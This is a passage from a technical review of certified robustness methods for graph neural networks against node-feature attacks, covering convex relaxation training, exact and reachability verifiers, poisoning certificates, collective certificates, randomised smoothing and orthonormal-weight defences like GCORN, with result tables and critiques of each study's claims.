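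The certified bound is differentiable, so a training program can raise it directly. One option, which earlier work on ordinary neural networks had used, is to compute the usual cross-entropy loss from the worst-case bounds instead of the actual scores. This loss keeps rewarding larger margins, so it pushes the model to be very confident even under the worst change, and even where its prediction is wrong. The robust hinge loss avoids this by asking for a fixed margin M and no more:

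$$\sum_{y\ne y^*}\max\{0,\ M-b(y^*,y)\},$$

where $b(y^*,y)$ is the certified lower bound on the margin. Once every bound reaches M, the loss is zero. The program adds this to the ordinary loss, which it computes on the real network, so the relaxation affects only the robustness term.

In the most successful version, the hinge loss also covers the unlabelled nodes, with the model's own predictions as $y^*$. Zügner and Günnemann set M to ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, for labelled nodes and to ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for unlabelled ones. The smaller margin requires less confidence on unlabelled nodes, since their predicted labels may be wrong.

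The table shows the results of training with Q = 12, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Dataset | Training | Certified at Q = 12 | Average largest certified Q | Accuracy, labelled | Accuracy, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Ordinary | 17% | 6.8 | 100% | 67% |
| CiteSeer | Robust cross-entropy | 58% | **18.6** | 99% | 69% |
| CiteSeer | Robust hinge, all nodes | **76%** | 18.5 | 99% | 68% |
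| Cora-ML | Ordinary | 54% | 16.4 | 100% | 83% |
| Cora-ML | Robust cross-entropy | 77% | **38.6** | 100% | 83% |
| Cora-ML | Robust hinge, all nodes | **91%** | 35.6 | 100% | 83% |
| PubMed | Ordinary | 15% | 5.8 | 99% | 86% |
| PubMed | Robust cross-entropy | 62% | **50.7** | 88% | 84% |
| PubMed | Robust hinge, all nodes | **63%** | 47.6 | 90% | 86% |

Robust training with unlabelled nodes more than quadrupled the share of certified nodes on CiteSeer and PubMed without lowering accuracy on unlabelled nodes. Accuracy matters as much as the certificates because a model that didn't use the features would get a certificate for every node. On PubMed, accuracy on the labelled nodes fell from 99% to 90%, close to the accuracy on unlabelled nodes, which suggests that the ordinary model had overfitted.

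Robust cross-entropy certifies nodes up to a higher Q on average on all three datasets, although the hinge loss certifies more nodes at Q = 12. The hinge loss does not reward robustness beyond the training budget, so it suits a defender who has a particular budget in mind. On CiteSeer, raising the training budget from Q = 12 to Q = 48 lowered accuracy on the labelled nodes from 99% to 87%, but only from 68% to 66% on the unlabelled ones.

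The robust CiteSeer model has no certificate for 24% of nodes, so Zügner and Günnemann go too far when they write that an attack with up to 12 flips cannot harm it. A certificate also doesn't mean that the predicted label is correct. The model's accuracy over all CiteSeer nodes is about 71%, so if 76% have certificates, at least 5% have a certified label that is wrong.

The training also used the clean features of the nodes that the certificates cover, including the test nodes. The proofs are valid for those nodes, but the share of certified nodes could be lower among those that join the graph later.

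### Which nodes get certificates

Nodes surrounded by others of the same predicted class are easier to certify. Zügner and Günnemann define a neighbourhood's purity as the share of nodes within two hops that have the same predicted class as the target node. Almost all the Cora-ML nodes that they could certify for 50 or more feature flips had a purity of at least 80%. In the six-node path, too, the nodes whose label a single edit can change are the ones next to the boundary between the two groups.

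Nodes with a medium number of links were the most robust. Each neighbour has a large influence on a target with few links, while a target with many links gives the attacker more places to make changes, according to Zügner and Günnemann.

That explanation does not fit well with the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, in which attacks with up to five changes rarely succeeded against well-connected nodes. An attacker with a fixed budget has more flips to choose from around such a node, but each flip usually has less weight. Part of the decline may come from the method, which computes the bounds on each hidden unit as if the attacker could use the entire budget against that unit alone. A target with 50 neighbours depends on 51 × 32 = 1,632 hidden units, and no attacker could push them all to their bounds at once. Well-connected nodes may therefore lack certificates more often without being easier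 to attack.

### Tracking shared uncertainty

A bound can also become loose because the same uncertain feature reaches the target by several routes. Suppose a feature can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and reaches the target by two routes with weights 1 and −1. The two contributions always cancel, so their sum is 0, but a method that bounds each route separately would give a range of −2 to 2.

*Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features and Uncertain Graph Structure* (Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2024) tracks which values depend on the same uncertain inputs. It describes the set of possible feature tables as a central table plus multiples of other tables, where each multiplier varies between −1 and 1. The same multipliers are used to describe every later layer, so contributions with a common source can still cancel. When only the features are uncertain,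 the method computes the averaging over neighbours exactly, and only the activation functions add error. It also allows uncertain links and activation functions other than ReLU.

Ladner and colleagues provide little experimental evidence about whether node labels survive feature changes. They changed features only in two collections of protein graphs, Enzymes and Proteins, where the network assigns one label to each whole graph. They allowed each scaled feature to change by at most 0.001 because they could easily find working attacks at larger distances. On the Cora citation network, they varied the links but not the features, since small changes to binary data have no clear meaning.

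Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, represent the possible features differently and solve small linear programs to bound the inputs of each ReLU. They compared their tool, GNNV, with CORA, the toolbox that contains Ladner and colleagues' method. CORA is unrelated to the Cora dataset.

| Graphs | Largest change per feature | Verified by CORA | Verified by GNNV | Seconds per graph, CORA | Seconds per graph, GNNV |
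|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | 0.005 | 37 of 81 | 45 of 81 | 0.16 | 8.00 |
| Enzymes | 0.010 | 3 of 81 | 9 of 81 | 0.18 | 24.73 |
| Proteins | 0.020 | 124 of 167 | 139 of 167 | 0.14 | 16.53 |

GNNV verified more graphs but took 50 to 137 times as long per graph in these tests. Tumlin and colleagues describe giving each feature a single multiplier for all the nodes, so a feature would rise or fall at every node together. Ladner and colleagues give every feature of every node its own multiplier. If the GNNV program follows its description, it verifies a much smaller set of changes than CORA does, which also favours it in the comparison, and its proofs don't cover an adversary who raises a feature at one node and lowers it at another.

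GNNV can also bound outputs for single nodes. Tumlin and colleagues used it on graph neural networks that predict voltages in power grids, where the nodes are junctions and the links are transmission lines. They proved that 72% to 83% of the predicted voltages, depending on the grid, stayed within safe limits when each power input could vary by up to 1%. Letting the line features vary by 1% as well lowered these shares by at most 0.2 percentage points. These models predict numbers rather than classes, but the method of cutting out the target's neighbourhood is the same as in 2019.

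### Exact answers

An exact verifier uses no relaxation and, if it finishes, returns either a proof of robustness or an attack. GNNev, described in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, uses a solver to check whether any permitted change lets another class score at least as high as the target's label. It starts with only the last layer and bounds on that layer's inputs. If the solver finds no attack, the node is robust and the search stops. Otherwise, GNNev adds the preceding layer and checks again, continuing until it has included the whole network.

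For feature changes, GNNev uses a permitted range for each feature of each node instead of the budgets q and Q. The attacker can change any number of features and nodes within those ranges. The tests covered 1,000 correctly classified nodes from each of two fraud-detection graphs, built from Amazon and Yelp data. In each run, one feature could vary between its lowest and highest values in the data, and all the others stayed fixed. The models had three layers and averaged over neighbours.

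Every run finished within the limit of five minutes per node. Changing the most damaging feature alone was enough to flip 75.8% of the labels. On Yelp, changing any one of 13 of the 32 features was enough to flip about half the labels. On Amazon, letting username length vary between 1 and 10 characters flipped 29.1% of the labels.

These figures assume an attacker who is strong in one respect, able to change the feature at every node within three hops of the target. The sampled nodes had up to 200 others within that distance, and a fraudster who controls a few accounts could not rename them all. The results still show how much a model can depend on a feature that is trivial to fake. They also suggest using exact verification to find such features so they can be removed before deployment.

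The sampling excluded nodes with more than 200 others in reach, so the tests don't show how GNNev performs on larger neighbourhoods. The nodes had only 25 or 32 features, compared with thousands in the citation networks. The relaxed method from 2019 remains useful for such data because its computation time grows slowly with the number of features and its bound can guide training.

### Features changed before training

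All the certificates above concern a model with fixed weights. If an attacker edits the features before training, the weights change too, and the proof no longer applies. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) presents the first certificates for graph neural networks against this kind of poisoning.

The adversary controls some nodes and may move each one's feature vector by up to a distance δ. The defender knows certain other nodes are clean. In a backdoor attack, the adversary also changes the features of the test node whose label they want to flip. A certificate must prove that the test node would keep its label if the model were trained on any permitted version of the features.

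Nobody can retrain a network on every version, so Gosch and colleagues use a known result about very wide networks. As the hidden layers grow without limit, training with a suitable loss gives the same predictions as a support vector machine with a particular measure of similarity between nodes, the neural tangent kernel. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the score of test node t is

$$f_t=\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,K_{ti},$$

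where m is the number of labelled nodes, $y_i$ is a node's label, $K_{ti}$ is its similarity to the test node and $\alpha_i$ is a weight between 0 and a constant C that training determines. The kernel takes the links into account, so editing one node's features also changes the similarities of nearby nodes.

Training such a machine is a convex problem, so a set of equations and inequalities describes its solution exactly. Gosch and colleagues put these conditions into the attacker's problem in place of the training. They then bound how far the permitted edits can move each similarity. Some conditions involve a choice, such as whether a weight is zero, which they express with two yes-or-no variables per labelled node. The result is a mixed-integer linear program for the smallest score in favour of the original label, and the label is safe if that score is positive.

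The problem gets harder as the number of labelled nodes grows, so the method suits graphs with few labels. With Cora's usual 140 training labels, a two-class version of the problem would have 280 yes-or-no variables, no matter how many unlabelled papers the graph contains.

The method can fail to certify a robust node because it bounds each similarity separately, although one edit changes many of them together. The proof holds with certainty only for infinitely wide networks. If the narrowest layer has h units, the proof holds with high probability, and the difference between the network's output and that of the infinitely wide one shrinks roughly as ln h/√h. This quantity is 0.61 for 32 units, the width used in 2019, and still 0.09 for 10,000 units. The certificates are therefore more informative about a type of network than about a small trained model.

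*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses the same kernel to compute exact certificates for wide networks when an attacker flips training labels. Flipping a label doesn't change any feature or link, so the similarities stay fixed and need no bounds. An exact certificate for poisoned features would have to account for how all the similarities change together after each edit.

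## One set of changes against all nodes at once

The certificates described so far test each node separately against the full budget. Counting the nodes that fail usually overstates how many labels one attack could flip, because the adversary can alter the graph differently in each test but must choose a single altered graph in a real attack.

Suppose the adversary may reverse one feature in the six-node path, where each node's label is the sign of the average feature over that node and its neighbours.

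| Feature reversed | Label that flips |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None |
| 3 or 4 | Node 4 |
| 5 or 6 | Node 5 |

No single reversal flips both nodes, so at least five labels always survive, but separate checks guarantee only four.

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) presents the first method for proving how many labels stay the same under any single attack. The method dates from 2021, and later studies build on it.

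### Dividing one budget among all the certificates

The method starts with an ordinary certificate for each node, called a base certificate. This gives $p_n$, the smallest number of feature changes for which the certificate can no longer guarantee node n's label. The method also records which nodes' features are used in node n's prediction, and only changes at those nodes count towards $p_n$.

A program then looks for the division of the budget that breaks the most certificates:

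$$\max_{b,\,t}\ \sum_n t_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_m \psi_{nm}\,b_m\ \ge\ p_n t_n\ \text{ for every } n,\qquad \sum_m b_m\le r .$$

Here $b_m$ is the number of changes at node m, r is the global budget, and $\psi_{nm}$ is 1 if node n's prediction uses node m's features and 0 otherwise. The variable $t_n$ is 1 if the changes break node n's certificate and 0 otherwise. If the maximum is 30 in a graph of 100 nodes, at least 70 labels stay the same under any attack within the budget. The number may be higher, since breaking a node's certificate doesn't always change its label.

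Extra linear constraints can set a local budget for each node or limit how many nodes the adversary controls, even if the base certificates don't account for such limits.

On the six-node path, the program as written does no better than separate checks. Nodes 4 and 5 both have $p_n=1$, and both use the features of nodes 4 and 5. The program counts changes without considering their direction, so one change at node 4 appears to break both certificates. The full method solves the problem here by using separate budgets for additions and deletions. If +1 means that a word is present and −1 that it is absent, only a deletion can flip node 4 and only an addition can flip node 5. A single change cannot flip both, so the method guarantees five labels.

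In a large graph, the program helps even without this refinement. For 100 disconnected copies of the path (600 nodes), again with one change allowed, separate checks guarantee 400 labels. The program guarantees 598, because a change in one copy cannot affect the others. The exact number is 599.

The gain depends on locality. Suppose it takes p changes to break any certificate, and each node's features affect at most M predictions. Each change then counts towards at most M certificates, so r changes can break at most rM/p of them. In a graph of 2,110 papers, with p = 10 and M = 50, an adversary with 100 changes can break at most 500 certificates, so about three quarters of the labels are safe. Checking each node separately guarantees none of the labels once the adversary can make ten changes.

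Each additional GCN layer increases M. When each prediction uses the features of every node, M equals the number of nodes in the graph. Any ten changes then break all the certificates, so the collective method has no advantage over checking each prediction separately.

### Letting certificates break by fractions

Finding the best whole-number division is slow. On Cora, the time to compute one certificate against word deletions rose from 0.35 seconds to 94 hours as the budget grew, and Schuchardt and colleagues had to stop at budgets of around ten. In practice they let all variables take fractional values, which gives a linear program. The adversary can then make half a change or break a third of a certificate. As with Zügner and Günnemann's relaxation, these extra options can weaken the guarantee but not invalidate it.

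Where both versions were computable, the fractional one lost at most about 4% of the labels. It took 2 seconds on Cora, 0.3 seconds on CiteSeer and 336 seconds on the much larger PubMed network.

### A vote over noisy copies

Most of the base certificates in these experiments came from randomised smoothing, which *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) adapted to graphs. This method runs the network on many noisy copies of the feature table and gives each node the label predicted most often. The proof uses only how often each label is predicted, so it works for any graph neural network, unlike the convex relaxation of 2019, which requires the weights of a particular kind of model.

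The certificate bounds how far a change in the input can shift the vote. Suppose the noise deletes each word that is present with probability 0.6 and adds each absent word with probability 0.01, and a paper gets the label "theory" in 95% of copies. An adversary then adds one word to the paper. Before the addition, 99% of copies lacked this word. Afterwards only 60% do, because the noise deletes it from those copies. In the worst case, the network predicts "theory" only when the word is absent, and the share of "theory" falls to 0.95 × 0.60/0.99, or 58%. This is still a majority, so adding the word cannot change the label.

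Deleting a word does less damage than adding one. It raises the share of copies without the word from 60% to 99%. At worst, the 5% of votes for other labels all came from such copies, so those votes grow by a factor of 0.99/0.60 to about 8%, and "Theory" keeps about 92%. By the same reasoning, this certificate covers up to four deletions but only one addition.

Earlier methods for discrete data used the same rate for additions and deletions, which works badly for word features. A Cora-ML paper could contain any of 2,879 words, so an addition rate of 10% would add about 288 random words. With both rates at 10%, the largest number of changes that Bojchevski and colleagues could certify a GCN against averaged 2.0. With the separate rates in the example, the average was 10.0 deletions or 3.4 additions. The adversary may make these changes anywhere in the graph, including at the target node.

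The guarantee covers the vote, not the original network. It is probabilistic because the program estimates the vote shares from a sample. Schuchardt and colleagues used a million copies per certificate and reached 99% confidence for all the labels together.

They also prove that, with this base certificate, the whole-number version of their method is tight, meaning that some network with the same vote shares and reach would lose exactly as many labels as the program reports. A better guarantee therefore has to use more information about the network, such as which words matter at which nodes.

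### How much the collective step adds

Schuchardt and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 20 labelled nodes per class and certified all nodes outside the training and validation sets. Besides the citation networks, they used two small graphs of about 870 documents each, from Reuters and WebKB, with links between similar texts. The table shows the study's average certifiable budget for GCNs under separate checks and under the collective certificate.

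| Graph | Base certificate | Permitted changes | Separate checks | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Randomised smoothing | Word deletions | 7.2 | 351.7 |
| Reuters | Randomised smoothing | Word deletions | 6.5 | 265.6 |
| WebKB | Randomised smoothing | Word deletions | 8.1 | 309.3 |
| CiteSeer | Convex relaxation | Word additions, at most 21 per paper | 17.1 | 971.4 |

These averages are taken over budgets, with each budget weighted by the share of labels the study can guarantee there, so many large budgets with small shares can dominate the result. If a method guaranteed half of the labels for budgets up to 10 and only 2% for budgets from 11 to 1,000, its average would be 397. The average of 351 on CiteSeer therefore doesn't mean that a typical label survives 351 deletions.

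On Cora-ML, with 21 word deletions allowed, the collective certificate guaranteed 76.9% of a GCN's labels. In a test that also allowed link deletions, checking each node separately could guarantee half of the labels against at most 6 word deletions, while the collective certificate could guarantee half against up to 39. When the adversary could add and delete words, the collective certificate guaranteed 30% to 60% of labels at some budgets where separate checks guaranteed none.

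The gain is therefore large even by the stricter measure, and it brings the certificates closer to realistic global attacks. Ma, Ding and Mei, for example, changed 28 features at each of 27 Cora papers, or 756 in total, which is still far above a budget of 39.

A better base certificate also helps. Soft medoid aggregation, which reduces the influence of neighbours with unusual features, raised the certified share at 21 deletions to 88.3%. RGCN, another model designed to resist attacks, reached 74.0%, which is lower than the ordinary GCN.

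Separate checks gave the highest shares on Cora-ML, while the collective certificate did so on PubMed. Schuchardt and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the graphs. Size probably matters too, because PubMed has seven times as many papers, so a fixed number of changes can reach a smaller part of it.

A collective certificate gives the number of labels that stay the same under attack, without identifying them. This suits a platform that wants to limit its overall error rate, but the owner of a particular account still needs a certificate for that account's node.

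### Predictions that depend on the whole graph

Some models have no fixed reach. APPNP, for example, spreads predictions over the entire graph, although distant nodes usually have little weight. In the first study, Schuchardt and colleagues certified APPNP by keeping only the 64 largest weights for each node and setting the rest to zero.

In *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) removed the need for a strict cut-off. They divided CiteSeer into five clusters. For each cluster's predictions, they added less noise to features in the same cluster and more to features in clusters with weaker connections to it. Heavy noise on distant features reduces accuracy only slightly and makes changes to them less harmful.

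The resulting certificates give less weight to changes far from the node being certified. Suppose a graph has two clusters, and a certificate breaks when the number of changes in its own cluster plus a fifth of the number in the other reaches four. Four changes in one cluster break the certificates there, but an adversary needs eight to break those in both. The 2021 method would give every change full weight, so four changes anywhere would break all the certificates.

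On CiteSeer, this localised noise gave APPNP a better combination of accuracy and certified robustness than uniform noise with separate checks, especially against deletions. In some cases it also raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points. The comparison is fair because both methods used 500,000 noisy copies in total, which the localised method had to divide among five clusters. On image segmentation, most of the localised method's advantage disappeared when both methods used the same total number of copies. The study defines average certifiable budget differently from the 2021 study, so their figures are not comparable.

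### An attacker who controls whole nodes

An attacker who has taken over an account can rewrite the whole profile, so a guarantee against ten deleted words is of little use. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) certifies labels against an adversary who can set all the features of a few nodes to any values.

Their program again takes a vote over random copies. In each copy, it deletes each link with probability $p_d$ and masks each node's features with probability $p_a$, replacing them all with a learned vector that is the same for every node. An attacker node can influence the target only in copies where its features are not masked and a path still connects it to the target. If this happens for at least one attacker node in a share Δ of the copies, the winning label can lose at most Δ of the vote and the runner-up can gain at most Δ. The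 winning label is therefore safe if it leads by more than 2Δ.

For one attacker node with a single route of ℓ links to the target, the share is

$$\Delta=(1-p_d)^{\ell}\,(1-p_a).$$

The next table applies this to $p_d=0.31$ and $p_a=0.794$, settings at which a graph attention network was 79% accurate on Cora-ML. It assumes each attacker node has only one route to the target.

| Nodes the attacker controls | Δ | Lead needed (percentage points) |
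|---|---|---|
| One node two links away | 10% | 20 |
| One direct neighbour | 14% | 28 |
| Four direct neighbours | 46% | 92 |
| Five direct neighbours | 54% | Impossible |

Distant attackers are easier to guard against because their messages must cross more links. The last row shows a weakness of the method, which is that once Δ reaches 50%, no lead is large enough, however consistently the network votes. The model in this example also receives the target's own features unmasked, which improves accuracy but removes the guarantee against an attacker who controls the target.

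The certificate doesn't depend on the number of features per node, so it works equally well for 2,879 words and for a long embedding. It also needs far fewer copies than a method that counts word changes. On Cora-ML, 2,000 copies were enough, and the computation took 17 seconds, compared with up to 25 minutes for the 2020 method.

Removing links also strengthens the guarantee, because it leaves fewer routes for an attacker's messages. Scholten and colleagues used a preprocessing method that cut the number of directed links in Cora-ML from 15,962 to 14,606. Certified robustness improved considerably, and accuracy stayed at about 80%. The proof applies only if the attacker acts after this step and cannot influence which links are removed.

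These certificates still treat each target separately. Scholten and colleagues expect a collective version to be much stronger, because an adversary who controls only a few nodes cannot be in the direct neighbourhood of every target at once.

### Collective certificates since 2022

Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, combined the two ideas for an attacker who adds nodes with arbitrary features. Each added node could have up to six links in Cora-ML and four in CiteSeer. They certified 100 correctly classified test nodes at a time, with these results for a GCN or GAT under heavy noise:

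| Nodes added | CiteSeer, separate | CiteSeer, collective | Cora-ML, separate | Cora-ML, collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% | 100% | 97.8% |
| 50 | 0% | 93.0% | 100% | 94.8% |
| 100 | 0% | 86.2% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 140 | 0% | 81.2% | 0% | 86.2% |

Checking each node separately fails abruptly because it means assuming that the adversary can direct all the added nodes at that node. The collective certificate declines gradually because a link used against one target cannot also be used against another.

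But at small budgets, the collective certificate guarantees slightly fewer labels, at least partly because of the fractional program. Suppose ten certificates each need two changes to break, all ten predictions use the features of one node, and the adversary may make one change. Checking each certificate separately guarantees all ten labels. The fractional program lets the single change break half of every certificate, so it guarantees only five. Lai and colleagues recommend computing both guarantees, which takes little extra computation because both use the same noisy copies.

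The noise also makes the high percentages less impressive. For CiteSeer, the program deleted each link with probability 0.9 and each node with probability 0.8, so a message from an added node could cross a direct link in only 2% of copies. For Cora-ML, the figure was 1%. Added nodes can't affect a model that ignores links, and this model comes fairly close to ignoring links. However, Lai and colleagues excluded settings that were less accurate than a network without links.

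These figures concern added nodes and links, so they don't show an improvement on the 2021 results for feature changes. Better base certificates could improve those results. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) develops new bounds for single nodes under feature changes. It notes that the 2021 method could combine these bounds, but focuses on the single-node case. Bahi (2026) still describes certified methods as limited to restricted attacks and modest budgets.

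Certificates against poisoning have also advanced, but for labels and links. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, divide the training labels or links among many networks and combine the networks' predictions by vote. Each altered label or added link affects only one network, so a large enough lead in the vote proves that a prediction is safe. They certify each node separately. Their method also uses node features to assign the labels or links to networks, so an attacker who could edit features might change many networks at once, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

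## Bounding the average effect instead of the worst one

A certificate fails if even one permitted change flips the label, however rare that change is. In *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024) instead consider how likely a change is to do harm. Abbahaddou's doctoral thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2025), repeats the theory and experiments with small corrections.

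### How often a change does harm

The adversary may change every node's features at once, but can move each node's row by a distance of at most ε. This is a local budget without a global one. It limits the size of the changes, so it suits continuous features.

The vulnerability of a model f is the probability that a random change within these limits moves its output by more than a set amount σ:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_\epsilon[f]=\Pr\left[\,\|f(A,\tilde X)-f(A,X)\|>\sigma\,\right],\qquad \max_n\|\tilde X_n-X_n\|\le\epsilon .$$

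A model is robust at level γ if this probability is at most γ.

Abbahaddou and colleagues point out that this probability, unlike most tests of defences, doesn't depend on a particular attack. A program can estimate it for any model by drawing random changes and counting how often the output moves too far, and they recommend this check alongside existing ones. The probability is also a natural measure for accidental errors, such as sensor noise.

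A bound on the average effect is much less informative about an adversary who searches for a harmful change. Random changes did almost no damage in Torkamani and Lowd's experiments or in those of *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, while carefully chosen changes of the same size did a great deal.

Abbahaddou and colleagues state a lemma that average robustness implies worst-case robustness. They argue that the worst changes are among those within the limits, so they can't be more probable than all harmful changes together. This shows that the worst changes are rare, but it doesn't rule them out. If one change in a million flips a label, the vulnerability is 0.0001%, but an attacker who finds that change succeeds every time.

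### Budget, weights and walks

For a GCN with L layers, Abbahaddou and colleagues prove the bound

$$\mathrm{Adv}_\epsilon[f]\;\le\;\gamma=\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\;\hat w_G\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W^{(\ell)}\|_\infty .$$

The size of a change at a node is the sum of the absolute changes to its numbers, and the norm of a weight table here is the largest sum of absolute values in any of its rows. A weight table can multiply the size of a change by at most its norm, and ReLU can't increase it, so the weight tables together can multiply it by at most the product of their norms.

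The bound accounts for neighbours through $\hat w_G$. The weight of an L-step route to a node is the product of the GCN's averaging weights along the route, where staying at a node counts as a step. Each node has a total, the sum of the weights of all such routes to it, and $\hat w_G$ is the largest total in the graph.

The theorem describes walks of length L − 1, but the proof uses L steps. With one layer, walks of length L − 1 would make the factor 1, but raising every feature by ε in the six-node path raises node 2's average by 1.07ε, so L steps must be right. With two layers, the totals are 0.89 for the end nodes, 1.06 for nodes 2 and 5, and 1.02 for nodes 3 and 4, so $\hat w_G$, the largest total, is 1.06.

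Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude that feature attacks do more damage in dense graphs because more walks carry a change. But in a GCN, each walk has less weight as the number of links grows. If every node has the same number of links, the factor is exactly 1, however many links that is. It is above 1 when a well-connected node has neighbours with few links. In a two-layer GCN, it is 1.67 for a node linked to nine others that have no other links.

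The next table gives the bound for a two-layer GCN on the six-node path, with ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5.

| Norm of each weight table | Product of norms | Largest possible shift | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.96 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

### A bound that also covers the worst change

No change can move the output too far, since the largest possible shift is 0.42 and the threshold is 0.5. This holds even though a γ of 0.85 seems to mean that up to 85% of changes could.

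The reason is in the proof, which starts by bounding the largest shift that any permitted change can cause. It then applies Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds σ with probability at most its mean divided by σ. The mean is hard to compute, so the proof substitutes the largest shift. When γ is 1 or less, the largest shift is no greater than σ, so the true probability of exceeding σ is zero. When γ is above 1, the bound gives no information, because every probability is at most 1.

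Although the definition concerns an average, the bound protects against an adversary who searches for damaging feature changes. It could also certify individual labels, because the changes to a node's class scores add up to at most the largest shift, and the node's margin can't fall by more than that. In the second row of the table, any label with a margin above 0.42 is safe.

This method takes much less computation than the certificates described earlier because it needs only the norms of the weight tables and the route totals, without a solver or thousands of noisy copies. However, it assumes that the most harmful change in one layer is also the most harmful in the next. *A Separation Principle* shows that in a GCN without ReLU, the worst shift depends on the norm of the combined weights, which can be much smaller than the product of the separate norms.

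A loose bound can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose model A's first layer multiplies two features by 2 and ½, and its second layer multiplies them by ½ and 2. The product of the layers' norms is 4, but the layers cancel out, so changes to the features keep their original size. Model B multiplies both features by 1.5 in each layer, so the product is 2.25 and changes grow by that factor. The bound is lower for model B, although model A is less sensitive. This remains true with ReLU.

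Abbahaddou and colleagues also give a bound for GIN, which adds up neighbours' features instead of averaging them:

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(bL\Delta+\epsilon\right)\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W^{(\ell)}\|_\infty ,$$

where b limits the size of the feature table and Δ is the largest number of links at any node. This bound stays above zero even when ε is zero and the adversary can't change anything, so it is of little use for small changes.

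### Keeping weights close to orthonormal

The GCN bound is lower when the weight tables have smaller norms, but shrinking the weights may not help, because the margins shrink too. Abbahaddou and colleagues' defence, GCORN, instead pushes each table towards being orthonormal, meaning that its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Multiplying by such a table never makes a vector longer, and it scales all of the table's directions equally.

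GCORN replaces each weight table W with a nearby orthonormal one by repeating a correction. In its simplest form, the correction is

$$\hat W_{k+1}=\hat W_k\left(I+\tfrac12\left(I-\hat W_k^{\top}\hat W_k\right)\right),\qquad \hat W_0=W .$$

A table stretches vectors by different factors in different directions. The correction turns each factor s into s(3 − s²)/2, so repeating it takes a factor of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. The program can first divide the table by its largest factor to ensure that the process converges. GCORN makes these corrections every time it runs the network during training. They are differentiable, so training can take them into account.

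The theorem uses the largest absolute row sum as its norm, which an orthonormal weight matrix doesn't necessarily minimise. With 16 columns, this sum can be as high as 4, even though the matrix's largest singular value is 1. The same proof also works with Euclidean distances, where the relevant norm is the largest singular value, so orthonormal weights contribute a factor of exactly 1.

### Accuracy under feature attacks

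Abbahaddou and colleagues tested GCORN on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, CS (a network of 18,333 computer scientists linked by joint papers), and a version of ogbn-arxiv with 31,971 papers. They normalised the features and treated them as continuous. The attacks were random noise at two strengths, PGD, and Nettack on 40 targets. Each cell shows percentage accuracy under attack, first for an ordinary GCN and then for GCORN.

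| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | CS | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, strength 0.5 | 68.4 → 77.1 | 57.8 → 67.8 | 68.3 → 73.1 | 85.3 → 89.8 | 68.2 → 69.1 |
| Noise, strength 1.0 | 41.7 → 57.6 | 38.2 → 57.3 | 60.1 → 65.8 | 69.9 → 81.3 | 66.4 → 67.3 |
| PGD | 54.1 → 71.1 | 52.3 → 65.6 | 66.1 → 72.3 | 71.3 → 79.6 | 67.5 → 68.1 |
| Nettack | 60.9 → 68.3 | 55.8 → 77.5 | 60.0 → 70.8 | 55.8 → 78.3 | 49.2 → 55.8 |

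GCORN raised accuracy in all 20 tests, by 9.8 points on average, and beat four other defences in 18 of them. One of the four, Parseval regularisation, is an older method from image recognition that also encourages orthonormal weights. It gained 7.1 points over the GCN on average, so most of the improvement seems to come from orthonormality itself rather than from how GCORN achieves it.

GCORN lost little accuracy in exchange for its robustness, scoring 78.8% on Cora without an attack, compared with 79.2% for the GCN. Training GCORN took 4.8 seconds on Cora, compared with 2.8 for the GCN, and 78.4 seconds on ogbn-arxiv, compared with 77.8. The added computation depends on the size of the weight matrices, not the graph, so the largest increase, from 6.1 to 15.5 seconds, was on CS, where each node has 6,805 features. A more precise correction raised GCORN's accuracy under noise on Cora from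 77.1% to 78.6%, but more than doubled its training time.

The attacks are hard to compare with those in earlier studies. If noise of strength 0.5 means a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of Cora's 1,433 features, it moves a paper's row by about 19, more than four times the average length of the original row of zeros and ones. Those tests therefore measure tolerance of very heavy noise. But Nettack did much less damage than in 2018, when it could also change links.

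The PGD results are more relevant to an adversary who searches for damaging changes, because PGD uses the model's gradients and GCORN doesn't hide them. But these results cover only one attack budget. Abbahaddou and colleagues also certified both models on Cora with randomised smoothing. GCORN had higher certified accuracy for every number of word additions and deletions they tried, which is the best evidence that its advantage isn't limited to particular attacks.

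### Starting weights and training time

The final weights depend partly on the random values that training starts from. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, add this dependence to the bound. They define risk by the worst permitted change, not the average one. If $W_0$ is a layer's starting table and $W_*$ the one that training converges towards, then after t epochs, or passes through the data,

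$$\|W_t\|\le 2^t\|W_0\|+2^{t+1}\|W_*\| .$$

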